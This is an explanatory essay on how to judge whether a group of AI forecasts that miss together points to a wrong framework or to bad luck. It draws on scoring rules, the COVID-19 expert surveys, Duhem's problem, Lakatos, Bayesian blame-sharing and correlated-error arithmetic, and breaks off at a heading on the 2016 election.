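# When many AI forecasts miss together: telling a wrong framework from bad luck

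## What it means for forecasts to miss together

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) assigns probabilities to something not yet known, such as the score the best system will get on an exam next year or the share of firms that will use AI. These forecasts often miss together and in the same direction. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI results on standard tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) both guessed too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Such misses may mean that the framework, the set of connected beliefs behind the forecasts, is wrong. The forecasters may also have had bad luck, used one wrong number or answered a badly worded question.

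Suppose a group of forecasters publishes ten forecasts on one day in January, all from the same framework. The forecasts cover ten different tests, including tests of programming, physics and translating legal contracts, and each gives a 10% chance that some AI system will pass by December. By December, AI systems have passed all ten. A miss is an outcome that a forecast considered unlikely, so the group has ten misses, all from expecting too little of AI.

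If the ten tests were independent, the chance of AI passing all ten was 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in ten billion. Hardly anyone could keep the framework after that. But suppose all ten forecasts reflected a single doubt, a 10% chance that some laboratory would find a much better training method that would let AI pass every test. If a laboratory then finds it, the ten forecasts were effectively one forecast, which had a one in ten chance of failing. The discovery is a common shock, and the misses it causes are a shared miss. Most real groups of ten forecasts provide somewhere between one and ten independent pieces of evidence, depending on the error correlation, which measures how strongly the errors of two forecasts move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

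Forecasts can also succeed together. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who must answer many questions about politics in 2025 and puts the coming presidential election at 50/50. If this forecaster picks one winner and answers every question as if that candidate had won, they get an excellent score half the time and fail completely the other half, which gives them a better chance of topping a ranking than honest probabilities would. Forecasters' answers may also be linked because many people may now privately consult the same AI model, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) treats as a new kind of social influence on crowd forecasts.

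### Measuring a miss

Strictly, a forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster predicts a test score with a median of 40 and a spread (standard deviation) of 10. If the distribution is a bell curve, the chance of a score above 50 is about 16%, and the chance of a score above 60 is about 2%. If the score turns out to be 60, the signed error is (60 − 40) / 10 = +2; a score of 20 would give −2. Dividing by the forecaster's spread matters because, with a spread of 25, the same score of 60 would give an error of only +0.8, which is unsurprising.

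Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Of 100 events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10%, about ten occur. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first is useful, because its forecasts are sharper, meaning more concentrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the usual aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

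A scoring rule combines both qualities into one number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The sharp weather forecaster scores 0 and the other 0.25. A 10% forecast of something that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. Someone who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 by saying 10%, 0.10 by saying 0%, and 0.13 by saying 30%. Such rules were first used in meteorology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). They do not show whether misses are related, so the ten forecasts in the made-up case average 0.81 whether the tests were unrelated or all depended on one discovery.

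### Eighteen experts in March 2020

The same confusion arose over a real group of misses. On 16 and 17 March 2020, as part of a series of surveys, researchers asked 18 experts in infectious-disease modelling how many COVID-19 cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. The experts' pooled forecast put 80% of its probability between 10,500 and 81,500. The count was 139,061, above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had given, as Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) found in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*

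When checking whether forecasters are calibrated, "the relevant averaging should happen across questions, not across predictors," Daniel Filan wrote on the discussion forum LessWrong. He was replying to a post there, *a quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, which argued that if the 18 experts were calibrated, about 14 should have had the outcome inside their 80% ranges, and only three did. Filan imagined everybody giving a centred 80% range, roughly 10 to 90, for the roll of a 100-sided die. The roll then falls inside everyone's range or no one's, so a count of 14 never occurs, however well calibrated the group. The post's writer withdrew the claim. Another reader pointed out that a range of 1 to 80 or 21 to 100 is just as good, so the all-or-nothing result depends on people choosing the same range. Experts who read the same papers probably come close to that.

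Filan's argument answers the objection that so many experts missed, but it doesn't excuse an individual who gave the outcome a tiny probability. McAndrew and Reich (2022), who ran the survey and describe it in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked each expert for the smallest, most likely and largest possible number, not for an 80% range. They converted each answer into a triangular distribution with zero probability beyond its ends. If the answers are taken literally, 15 experts thought the outcome impossible, and correlation between them can't excuse that. It seems likelier that many of them understood "largest possible" as a plausible high figure. McAndrew and Reich later switched to asking for percentiles, "to more clearly communicate the predictions we meant to elicit".

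Not everything these experts forecast went wrong. Their pooled 80% range for deaths in 2020 ran from 195,000 to 1.2 million, and the official count, 379,705, fell inside it. A range that wide is a weak test, but the result suggests that their understanding of epidemics was sounder than their two-week forecast.

Comparing the direction of errors across several outbreaks can help explain why forecasts missed. Experts overestimated the severity of the 2014 Ebola outbreak and underestimated that of the 2020 pandemic. Misses in both directions suggest that the experts' ranges were too narrow. If every forecast had missed on the low side, a misplaced median would be a likelier explanation. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts for 75% ranges on four quantities. On average, 1.8 of the four outcomes fell within an expert's ranges, where three should have, though the four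 questions were correlated.

### What goes into a forecast

A framework rests on at least one core claim, and dropping that claim would make it a different framework. A simple example for AI is "more computing power brings more capability". That claim alone isn't enough to predict a test score. A forecaster also needs side assumptions (philosophers call them "auxiliary hypotheses"), such as "chips will be available", which can be replaced without changing the core claim. The forecaster also needs parameters, the numbers fed in, such as N in "efficiency doubles every N months", where efficiency means how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing.

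In an example with invented numbers, the best system scores 24 today, and each tenfold rise in effective computing power (hardware times efficiency) adds 10 points. Chip purchases will supply ten times the hardware in two years, and N is 12, so efficiency rises fourfold. Effective computing power therefore rises fortyfold, which adds 16 points and brings the median forecast to 40. The spread is 10.

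If the chips never arrive, the score comes out at 30, an error of −1. If more computing power brings no gain at all, the core claim is false and the score stays at 24, an error of −1.6. The size of a miss is therefore a poor guide to which part failed, since here even a completely false core claim would produce an ordinary-looking miss. An outcome of 60 would be easier to diagnose. To explain it by changing N alone, efficiency would have to double about every 2.8 months, a 400-fold gain in two years. Researchers can measure efficiency separately, and if it rose only tenfold, a wrong N cannot fully explain the score.

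### Five explanations and what each leads one to expect

A shared miss has five possible explanations. Each implies something different about the next forecasts, and that is the main way to tell them apart.

1. An unlucky draw: the forecasters had allowed for the outcome, at 10% say, and it came up. Forecasts made afresh from the new starting point should scatter on both sides of the median, with errors of about the stated size. Older forecasts that are still open may go on missing, but those misses come from the same event and add little evidence.

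2. A wrong parameter. Errors should share a sign and grow with the distance forecast. If N is really 6, the forecasts above fall 3 points short for each year ahead, so 6 points after two years and 12 after four. One corrected number should mend them all.

3. A failed side assumption. The misses should begin at an event one can date and stay within the forecasts that relied on the assumption, while forecasts of the form "if the chips arrive" hold up. When the COVID-19 post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter observed that epidemiologists model disease under given policies and do not make a career of predicting the policies. Another answered that this cannot explain errors in forecasts one week out, since infected people need days to develop symptoms, get a test and receive the result.

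4. A faulty question or measurement. Other measures of the same thing should show no miss, and a better question should remove it. Some readers suspected that FiveThirtyEight, the news site that published the experts' ranges, had printed the wrong date; a member of its staff replied that the graphic was correct. Even the outcome was unsettled, since the forum post used 122,653 cases and the survey's own database had 139,061.

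5. A wrong core claim. Misses should turn up in questions that have little in common except that claim, and they should return after each correction: the forecaster adjusts N to fit the programming tests, and the physics exams go wrong. People who reject the claim should do better on the same questions.

A single event can produce a long run of errors with the same sign, so such a run doesn't by itself show that a framework's core claim is wrong. In *Deciding Between Alternative Approaches In Macroeconomics* (2016), the econometrician David Hendry breaks down the error of a simple forecasting model in which a quantity drifts back each period towards its long-run average. The sources of error include a change in that average, bad estimates, a mismeasured starting point, an omitted variable and chance. When the average jumps from θ to θ*, the typical error is (1 − ρ)(θ* − θ), where ρ is the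 share of any gap from the average that survives into the next period. If the average jumps from 40 to 60 and ρ is 0.5, the forecasts are typically 10 too low in every later period until the forecaster updates the average. A sudden change like this in the average level or growth rate of the thing being forecast is called a location shift.

So the forecasts worth watching are those people make after they have had a chance to adjust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the second year of Steinhardt's exercise, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters kept underestimating. The first year's misses alone could not have shown this difference.

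### False and useless

A framework can be false and still be worth using for forecasts. Engineers use Newtonian physics daily, even though it is false. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes the general point that the simpler a model is, the more inaccuracy its users can tolerate.

A false model can also be worth keeping because it may predict better than the correct one. Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) splits the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts: the randomness of the outcome itself, the square of the bias (the error from having the wrong model), and the estimation variance (the error from fitting the model to a limited sample). Suppose the correct model has no bias but many quantities to estimate, giving it a variance of 9, while a crude model has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Leaving out the randomness, which is the same for both, the crude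 model's expected error is 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 9 for the correct model. This is consistent with the result in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) that in expectation no model can out-forecast the true one. That result concerns the true probabilities, whereas Shmueli's correct model has the right form but must still estimate its numbers from data.

A framework can be wrong even when its forecasts don't miss. In seismology, models in which earthquakes trigger further earthquakes may forecast real records better than their own simulated records, because real faults constrain events more than the models do. Forecasts whose errors are regularly smaller than their stated spread are also flawed, though this rarely causes trouble.

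Good forecasts are weak evidence for a theory. Carruth, Hooker and Oswald argued in 1998 that their economic model's good forecasts supported the wage theory behind it. *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance* (2005) uses their paper to show why forecast success is a poor way to judge models in general. Hendry gives the example of Japanese exports, which fell by 70% in 2008–2009. He estimated a conventional model on data from before the fall, then made a cruder version that projects from the latest value and the latest change. The cruder version was misspecified by construction, but it adapted quickly, and its mean squared error was 0.29 against 0.56 for the conventional model. Hendry concludes that forecast performance is no guide to whether a model is true or useful for policy. That seems too strong as a general rule. A crude model that forecasts better than a theory for one year after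 a shock is weak evidence against the theory, but the evidence would be much stronger if this lasted for twenty years in calm conditions.

A model's usefulness also depends on the task. In the fishery example of *The Forecast Trap* (2022), the model that predicts fish stocks more accurately leads the manager to set worse quotas, which leave fewer fish and bring in less money. The manager has little chance of noticing, because under those quotas the stocks and harvests keep matching the predictions.

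A framework can also be true but useless for forecasting, and this may be the case for AI. More computing power may well bring more capability, but if nobody can say how many chips there will be in five years, that claim can survive every miss without producing a useful forecast. When a model fails, Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), "we dissect it and figure out what went wrong". That suits someone who wants to understand, but someone who needs a forecast soon has to ask which rival would do better, and a few rounds may not be enough to tell. In the COVID-19 surveys, a commenter first found the experts ahead of the crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and then, with more data, found the crowd ahead again.

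## When a failed prediction counts against a theory

A false core claim and a false side assumption can produce the same miss, because no forecast follows from a core claim alone. Suppose a core claim C and a side assumption A together imply that AI will fail a certain test this year, and AI passes it. Then C and A cannot both be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) argued on such grounds that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pierre Duhem*). Philosophers call this Duhem's problem. In the mid-twentieth century, W. V. O. Quine extended it to every claim to knowledge (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

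Duhem thought physicists had to use their good sense to decide what to blame for a failed prediction. That is probably a fair description of what physicists do, but it is little help to forecasters who suspect their own good sense failed.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus, then the outermost known planet, had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity. Their calculation also assumed that they knew of every body heavy enough to matter. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each dropped that assumption, kept Newton's theory and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within about one degree of it.

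In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was moving around the Sun about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier made the same kind of repair, proposing one or more unseen bodies between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the unexplained motion from general relativity without adjusting any number to fit Mercury. This time the error was in the theory's core claim, Newton's account of gravity, which general relativity replaced.

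In 1859 an astronomer comparing the two repairs would have had good reason to bet on Vulcan. Astronomers told the repairs apart by looking for the planets. Each planet was a side assumption they could test without using the orbit it was meant to explain. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* identifies this as perhaps the weakest point in Duhem's problem, since scientists can often find separate evidence about the core claim or a side assumption. Forecasters can do the same by counting chips or measuring efficiency.

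### Repairs that predict and repairs that absorb

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted a rule that would treat the astronomers of 1859 as reasonable. In the simplest version of Karl Popper's philosophy, scientists should drop a theory once an observation contradicts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos objected that this standard makes too much of the history of science irrational, because so many scientists kept theories it would count as refuted.

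In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1969), an early statement of his view, Lakatos judged a whole series of theories that share a core claim, rather than a single theory. He called such a series a research programme. Scientists in the programme protect the core claim and change only the side assumptions. A programme is progressive if these changes predict something new and unexpected, and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate the last failure.

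Neptune passes both parts of the test. Vulcan was also a bold new prediction, but it passes only the first part. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested another repair for Mercury, that gravity weakens with distance very slightly faster than Newton thought. He chose the exponent, about 2.00000016 instead of 2, to match Mercury. The change also altered the predicted motion of the Moon, which then did not match observations. Hall's proposal could at least be checked in this way. If he had said that the exponent differs only for Mercury, he would have fitted the same observation without making any new prediction that could fail.

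The same criterion applies to forecasts. Suppose forecasters expected AI to fail a test, it passes, and they reply that the questions had leaked into the system's training data. Their explanation implies that scores will drop on new questions of the same difficulty, which can be checked within weeks. If scores do drop, the forecasters have learned something and their framework has gained support. If they reply instead that the test "never measured real ability", without saying which test would, they explain the miss but predict nothing new that could be checked.

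Lakatos set no deadline, however. A programme may degenerate for decades and then recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that if scientists may wait, they may as well wait a little longer, so the test never gives them a point at which to stop. As Mayo (1996) points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Lakatos also conceded that scientists can defend any core claim "progressively" by changing side assumptions.

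Lakatos replied that a deadline would not be an improvement. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Careful measurement contradicted him, putting chlorine at about 35.5. It took about a century for chemists to learn that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. A deadline would have made chemists abandon an idea that had a good deal of truth in it. Lakatos thought people could stay with a losing programme if they did not hide its record, and that journals and funders were free to stop supporting them.

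This is a reasonable answer in physics, where little is lost by waiting, but anyone who has to act on a forecast this year needs more than that. Forecasts come with dates, and forecasters can announce in advance how many failed repairs to their theory they will accept. Any such number is arbitrary, but choosing it before the misses at least prevents them from raising it afterwards.

### Sharing out the blame

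Philosophers who apply Bayes' rule to belief think they can replace Lakatos's verdicts with quantities. The rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a core claim has a probability of 0.8, a side assumption has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent. A miss is impossible if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise. Before the miss, the probability is 0.40 that both are true, 0.40 that only the core claim is true, 0.10 that only the side assumption is true, and 0.10 that neither is true. Multiplying each by the chance of a miss gives 0, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.30. The miss therefore lowers the probability of the core claim from 0.8 to 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, and lowers that of the side assumption further, from 0.5 to 0.05/0.30,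 or 0.17.

How much further misses lower the probability of the core depends on how they are related to the first. If a second forecast relied on an independent side assumption, also with a probability of 0.5, a second miss lowers the core to 0.50, and a third of the same kind lowers it to 0.33, halving the odds each time. The first side assumption recovers from 0.17 to 0.25 and then to 0.33, since a false core would explain all three misses. But if the second and third misses were bound to follow from the first, they add no evidence and the core stays at 0.67. It also stays there if all three forecasts relied on the same side assumption, even when the later misses were not certain, because anyone who still believes the core after the first miss has already given up that assumption and no longer expects the later forecasts to succeed.

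Forecasts rarely rule out an outcome completely. If the miss had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0 when both beliefs are true, confidence in the core would fall only to 0.71. The starting confidence in the side assumption matters much more. If it had been 0.95, the first miss would have lowered confidence in the core from 0.8 to 0.17. So when people say after a miss that they had always doubted the chip supply, their claim makes a large difference to the result, and only a probability written down beforehand can support it.

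#### The Moon and the rivals

The philosopher Jon Dorling used this kind of calculation in 1979 on an episode in astronomy. The Moon appeared to be speeding up over the centuries, and Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the effect from Newton's theory, which astronomers saw as a triumph. Adams, who had also predicted Neptune, later found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and once it was corrected, Newton's theory no longer gave the right answer. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the side assumption that nothing, such as friction from the tides, changes the Earth's rotation enough to affect how fast the Moon seems to move.

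*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) restates the case with simpler mathematics. Dorling gives Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the side assumption 0.6. Nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory also implied that the Moon would not speed up as it did, so he supposes that only a fiftieth of the belief in rivals went to theories that could explain the speeding up. The failed prediction then multiplies the odds on Newton's theory by 1/(1 + 1/50 × 1.5) = 100/103, where 1.5 is the odds on the side assumption. The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the side assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

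Swapping the starting probabilities gives a more surprising result. With the theory at 0.6 and the side assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 while the side assumption falls to 0.067, even though it started out more probable. Dorling concludes that how well the rivals explain the result matters most. The same holds in the made-up case above, where the core would have stayed at about 0.80 if its rivals had given the miss as low a probability as Newton's rivals gave the Moon result.

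Mercury's orbit fits this account too. Between 1859 and 1915, no successful rival theory explained why the orbit differed from Newton's prediction, so the discrepancy counted little against his theory. Once general relativity explained it, the same discrepancy became strong evidence against Newton's theory.

Dorling thinks the social sciences are usually in a worse position, because it is easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicted the result. His example is Karl Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most other theories had predicted, and no repair could save Marx's theory from serious damage. AI forecasts seem closer to this case than to the Moon example. Whether progress turns out fast or slow, some other group will usually have called it likely, so a miss should count against a framework more than physicists' habits would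 suggest.

#### When a miss helps the core

Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that the usual Bayesian solution begs the question against anyone who thinks Duhem's problem has no solution. He proposed a formula that doesn't depend on opinions about rivals. For independent beliefs, the core's new probability is P(C) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(C) × P(A)). With 0.8 for the core and 0.5 for the side assumption, this gives 0.67, as before. The formula always assigns more of the blame to the belief that was less probable at the start. With Dorling's reversed numbers, 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the side assumption, the theory's probability falls to 0.13, compared with Dorling's 0.56.

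The formula assumes that the outcome bears on the core only by showing that the core and the side assumption are not both true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued in 2005 that this condition is far stronger than it looks. An outcome usually carries other information. For example, the Moon's motion was also hard for most of Newton's rivals to explain. Strevens replied that the formula was meant to isolate the part of the evidence that comes from refuting the combination of core and side assumption. That reply defends the formula as philosophy, but a forecaster has to respond to all the evidence, so Fitelson and Waterman are right on the practical question.

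A miss can even raise the probability of the core. The earlier forecast of a score of 40 had the core claim that more computing power brings more capability. Suppose the score is 60 because efficiency improved faster than the side assumption allowed. That score would be even less likely if the core were false. The starting probabilities are still 0.8 for the core and 0.5 for the side assumption. If the miss has a probability of 0.5 when only the side assumption is false and 0.05 when the core is false, the probability of the core rises from 0.8 to 0.95. Dorling gives a real example, the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The result was off by a factor of two. Physicists still took it as strong support, because without such currents there was no reason to expect anything like it, and quantum mechanics later explained the missing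 factor.

A correct forecast can also count against the theory behind it. By Dorling's account, the physicist Robert Dicke had a theory of gravity that gave a figure for Mercury about five seconds of arc away from Einstein's, which matched the measurements almost exactly. Dicke argued that this match was mild evidence against Einstein. Astronomers had often revised such measurements by several seconds, and a theory that agrees with a number likely to change will probably disagree with its replacement. Physicists later abandoned Dicke's theory because of other experiments, but Dorling thinks the reasoning was sound. Similarly, a forecaster who gets an AI test score exactly right from a badly wrong count of chips has little reason to treat the match as support for their theory.

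All these calculations need starting probabilities, and Dorling chose his for long-dead astronomers when he already knew which belief they had blamed. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that reconstructing an episode this way does not settle which belief scientists *ought* to have blamed. Dorling partly answers this by varying the numbers. Whether the side assumption's starting probability is a little below 0.5, 0.99 or anywhere in between, the failed prediction still counts mostly against that assumption. But the objection still applies to any framework whose supporters supply the probabilities after a miss, because they can pick numbers that save the core.

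### Rejecting a framework without a rival

Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of the miss if the core is false, which depends on which rival theories are considered. Some statisticians think one can reject a model without having a rival. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends using the fitted model to simulate many datasets and checking whether the real data resemble them. If they clearly don't, something in the model is wrong, even if no one has a better one. Physicists around 1900 knew that Newtonian physics had problems, including its failure to fully explain Mercury's orbit, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

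Gelman also describes his study with Gary King of what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. Their model assumed that redrawing shifted the advantage between the parties by the same amount everywhere. They thought of an alternative only after plotting the data against the model and seeing that this assumption was false. In the new model, redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one.

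Strict Bayesians disagree. Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, wrote that tests without an alternative have "no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, people who are willing to consider other models should list them, give them probabilities and compute the result. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list everything that might be true. Adding "none of the above" to the list does not help, because nobody can say how probable the data would be under it.

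When the list of frameworks is too short, Bayes' rule can strongly favor a bad one. For example, two frameworks each forecast whether AI will pass 20 unrelated tests. One gives AI a 10% chance of passing each test and the other gives it 20%, and a reader starts out thinking the two frameworks equally likely to be right. AI passes ten tests. That result is about 315 times as probable under the second framework as under the first, so Bayes' rule gives the second a probability of 99.7%. Yet under the second framework, the chance of ten or more passes was about one in 400. Both frameworks' forecasts were far too low, and comparing the frameworks only with each other would not show this.

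Low probability isn't enough by itself to reject a model, though. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, and nobody rejects a fair coin after seeing one. To check a model, one first has to choose a feature that would look different if the model were wrong, such as the total number of passes. That choice already implies a rough rival, in this case that AI is improving faster than both frameworks allow. A strict Bayesian could fairly say that the checker has a rival and hasn't written it down. Gelman acknowledges that his philosophy needs more work, according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019).

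So people can reject a framework without having a rival, if rejecting it means they stop trusting its probabilities. But they need other probabilities, however crude, to answer the next forecasting question.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

By August 2007, Goldman Sachs's flagship hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if daily losses followed a bell curve. A loss of five standard deviations or more should occur about once in 14,000 years, and the expected wait for one of eight is much longer than the age of the universe. For a 25-standard deviation loss, the wait is about 10 to the power of 135 years, and a single such day is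 about as likely as winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

Dowd and colleagues make no comparison with a rival model, and with numbers like these they hardly need one. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the comparison for an earlier case, the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, after which at least two of its partners spoke of a "10 sigma" event (sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation). A bell curve gives such an event a chance of about one in 10 to the power of 23. A rival distribution with heavier tails, meaning that extreme losses are much more common, gives it a far higher chance: about one in 5,000 for a Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Someone who had given this rival one chance in a billion of being right beforehand should favour it afterwards by more than 20 billion to one. Any sensible rival would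 beat the bell curve by a huge margin, so the bell curve can be rejected here without specifying one. This works far less well for ordinary misses, which even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes have.

It is a separate question which part of the bank's model failed. Defenders of the bad-luck explanation could say that real losses have heavy tails, so extreme days are less rare than a bell curve implies. With the same Student's t distribution, a 25-standard-deviation loss comes about once in 300 years, which is still very unlucky, especially several days in a row, but no longer practically impossible. Dowd and colleagues dismiss heavy tails in a footnote because moving the decimal point by a hundred places would still leave the event practically impossible, but heavy tails can move it much further than that. The model's standard deviation may also have been too low. If the true figure that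 month was ten times the model's, the loss was a 2.5-standard-deviation event, which even a bell curve produces about once in 160 trading days. Turbulent days tend to come together, so a run of them would be less surprising than the lottery comparison suggests.

The bell curve is a side assumption and the standard deviation is a parameter. The bank could have replaced both and kept its beliefs about why its trades should make money. Viniar said that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be". By Lakatos's test, raising the estimate after the loss only accounts for that loss, without predicting anything new. A better repair would have included a prediction of how often losses of a given size should occur over the next few years, which others could check by counting them.

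Dowd and colleagues point out that investors had to conclude that their managers were either incredibly unlucky or incompetent. Bear Stearns, UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup also announced massive losses in 2007. In 1998, at least sixty people with doctorates in finance had lost heavily on trades like those of Long-Term Capital Management, using identical methods of managing risk. Their errors were correlated, so sixty such failures are much weaker evidence than sixty independent ones.

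## How much evidence a group of misses carries

A formula gives a rough idea of how much correlated errors weaken the evidence from a group of misses. If the errors of n forecasts have the same correlation ρ for every pair, the average of the forecasts carries as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. This effective number of forecasts is n when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. Fifteen forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 carry about as much evidence as 15/9.4, or 1.6, independent forecasts.

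The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) is a standard reference. To save on travel, a survey firm may interview 20 people in each of 50 neighbourhoods instead of 1,000 people scattered across a country. Neighbours tend to answer alike, so the 1,000 interviews hold less information than 1,000 independent ones. If the answers of two neighbours correlate at only 0.05, the interviews hold as much information as 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 513, independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied estimates from any set of dependent sources and found the upper limits on their combined value "remarkably low".

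### A shared part and a private part

The formula follows from a simple picture of forecast errors, the one-factor model. Each error is the sum of a part common to all the forecasts and a part of its own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this model for the mistakes of AI systems. With each error measured in units of the forecast's stated spread, it reads:

error of forecast i = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × Vᵢ

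U is the shared part, such as how fast training methods improved this year. Vᵢ is the private part, such as whether one test happened to contain many familiar questions. U and the Vᵢ are all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each error then has variance ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ because they share only U.

Every error contains the same U, so averaging leaves the variance of the shared part at ρ. The private parts partly cancel, and the average of n private parts has a variance of (1 − ρ)/n. So the variance of the average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. For m independent forecasts it would be 1/m, and setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

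Suppose ten forecasts miss in the same direction, by 1.5 standard deviations on average. The table shows how surprising that is if the framework is right. Its last column compares the framework with a rival that predicted every outcome would be 1.5 standard deviations higher, with the same spreads and correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number | Standard error of the average | Size of the miss in standard errors | Chance of such a miss if the framework is right | Likelihood ratio in favour of the rival |
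|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.32 | 4.7 | about 1 in a million | 77,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 1 in 46 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 1 in 20 | 3.9 |

Someone who starts 80% confident in the framework and 20% in the rival should drop to about 34% confidence in the framework if ρ is 0.5, and to about 50% if ρ is 0.8. If the forecasts were independent, confidence in the framework would fall to nearly zero. A single forecast that missed by the same 1.5 standard deviations would give a likelihood ratio of 3.1, so when ρ is 0.8 the other nine forecasts add very little evidence.

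Adding forecasts of the same kind soon stops helping because the variance of their average cannot fall below ρ, so the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, going from 15 forecasts to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 1.60 to 1.67. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) observed this limit in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, where copies of one AI model bet against each other on the answers to factual questions. With 5 to 40 copies, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market was no more accurate than a single copy.

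### "They were all linked"

Misses on highly correlated forecasts are weaker evidence against the framework behind them, so forecasters may be tempted to claim a high correlation after they miss. But the correlation is part of what they believe about the world, and they should record it before they know the outcomes. Otherwise, saying the forecasts were all linked is another way to repair the framework after the fact.

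Forecasters can state a correlation with simple arithmetic. A forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of passing each of two tests can also estimate its chance of passing the second if it passes the first. If that estimate is 55%, the correlation between the two outcomes is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.5. If it is still 10%, the forecaster is treating the outcomes as independent.

A group's other forecasts can also show whether it assumed the tests were independent. Suppose it gives each of ten tests a 10% chance and says it is 99% sure that AI will pass no more than three. The 99% figure comes from treating the tests as independent. If all ten depended on a single discovery, the group could be only 90% sure. If AI then passes all ten, the group was wrong about how the tests were connected as well as how hard they were, so it cannot excuse its 10% estimates by saying that the tests were connected.

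Most forecasters publish forecasts one question at a time and don't say how the questions are linked, which doesn't mean they consider them independent. A reader of these forecasts has to choose a plausible range for ρ and check whether the conclusion changes within it. In the table, ten misses count against the framework even at 0.8, though only modestly. The same ρ also has to apply to successes, so a group that explains ten misses as one piece of bad luck cannot count ten hits from the year before as ten separate confirmations.

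Others can also use the next batch of forecasts to test the excuse that a single driver caused the misses. If the forecasts share one driver, they should succeed or fail together, and their errors should be close to one another even when they are large. Widely scattered errors would show that the forecasts were less connected than the group said.

### The 2016 election

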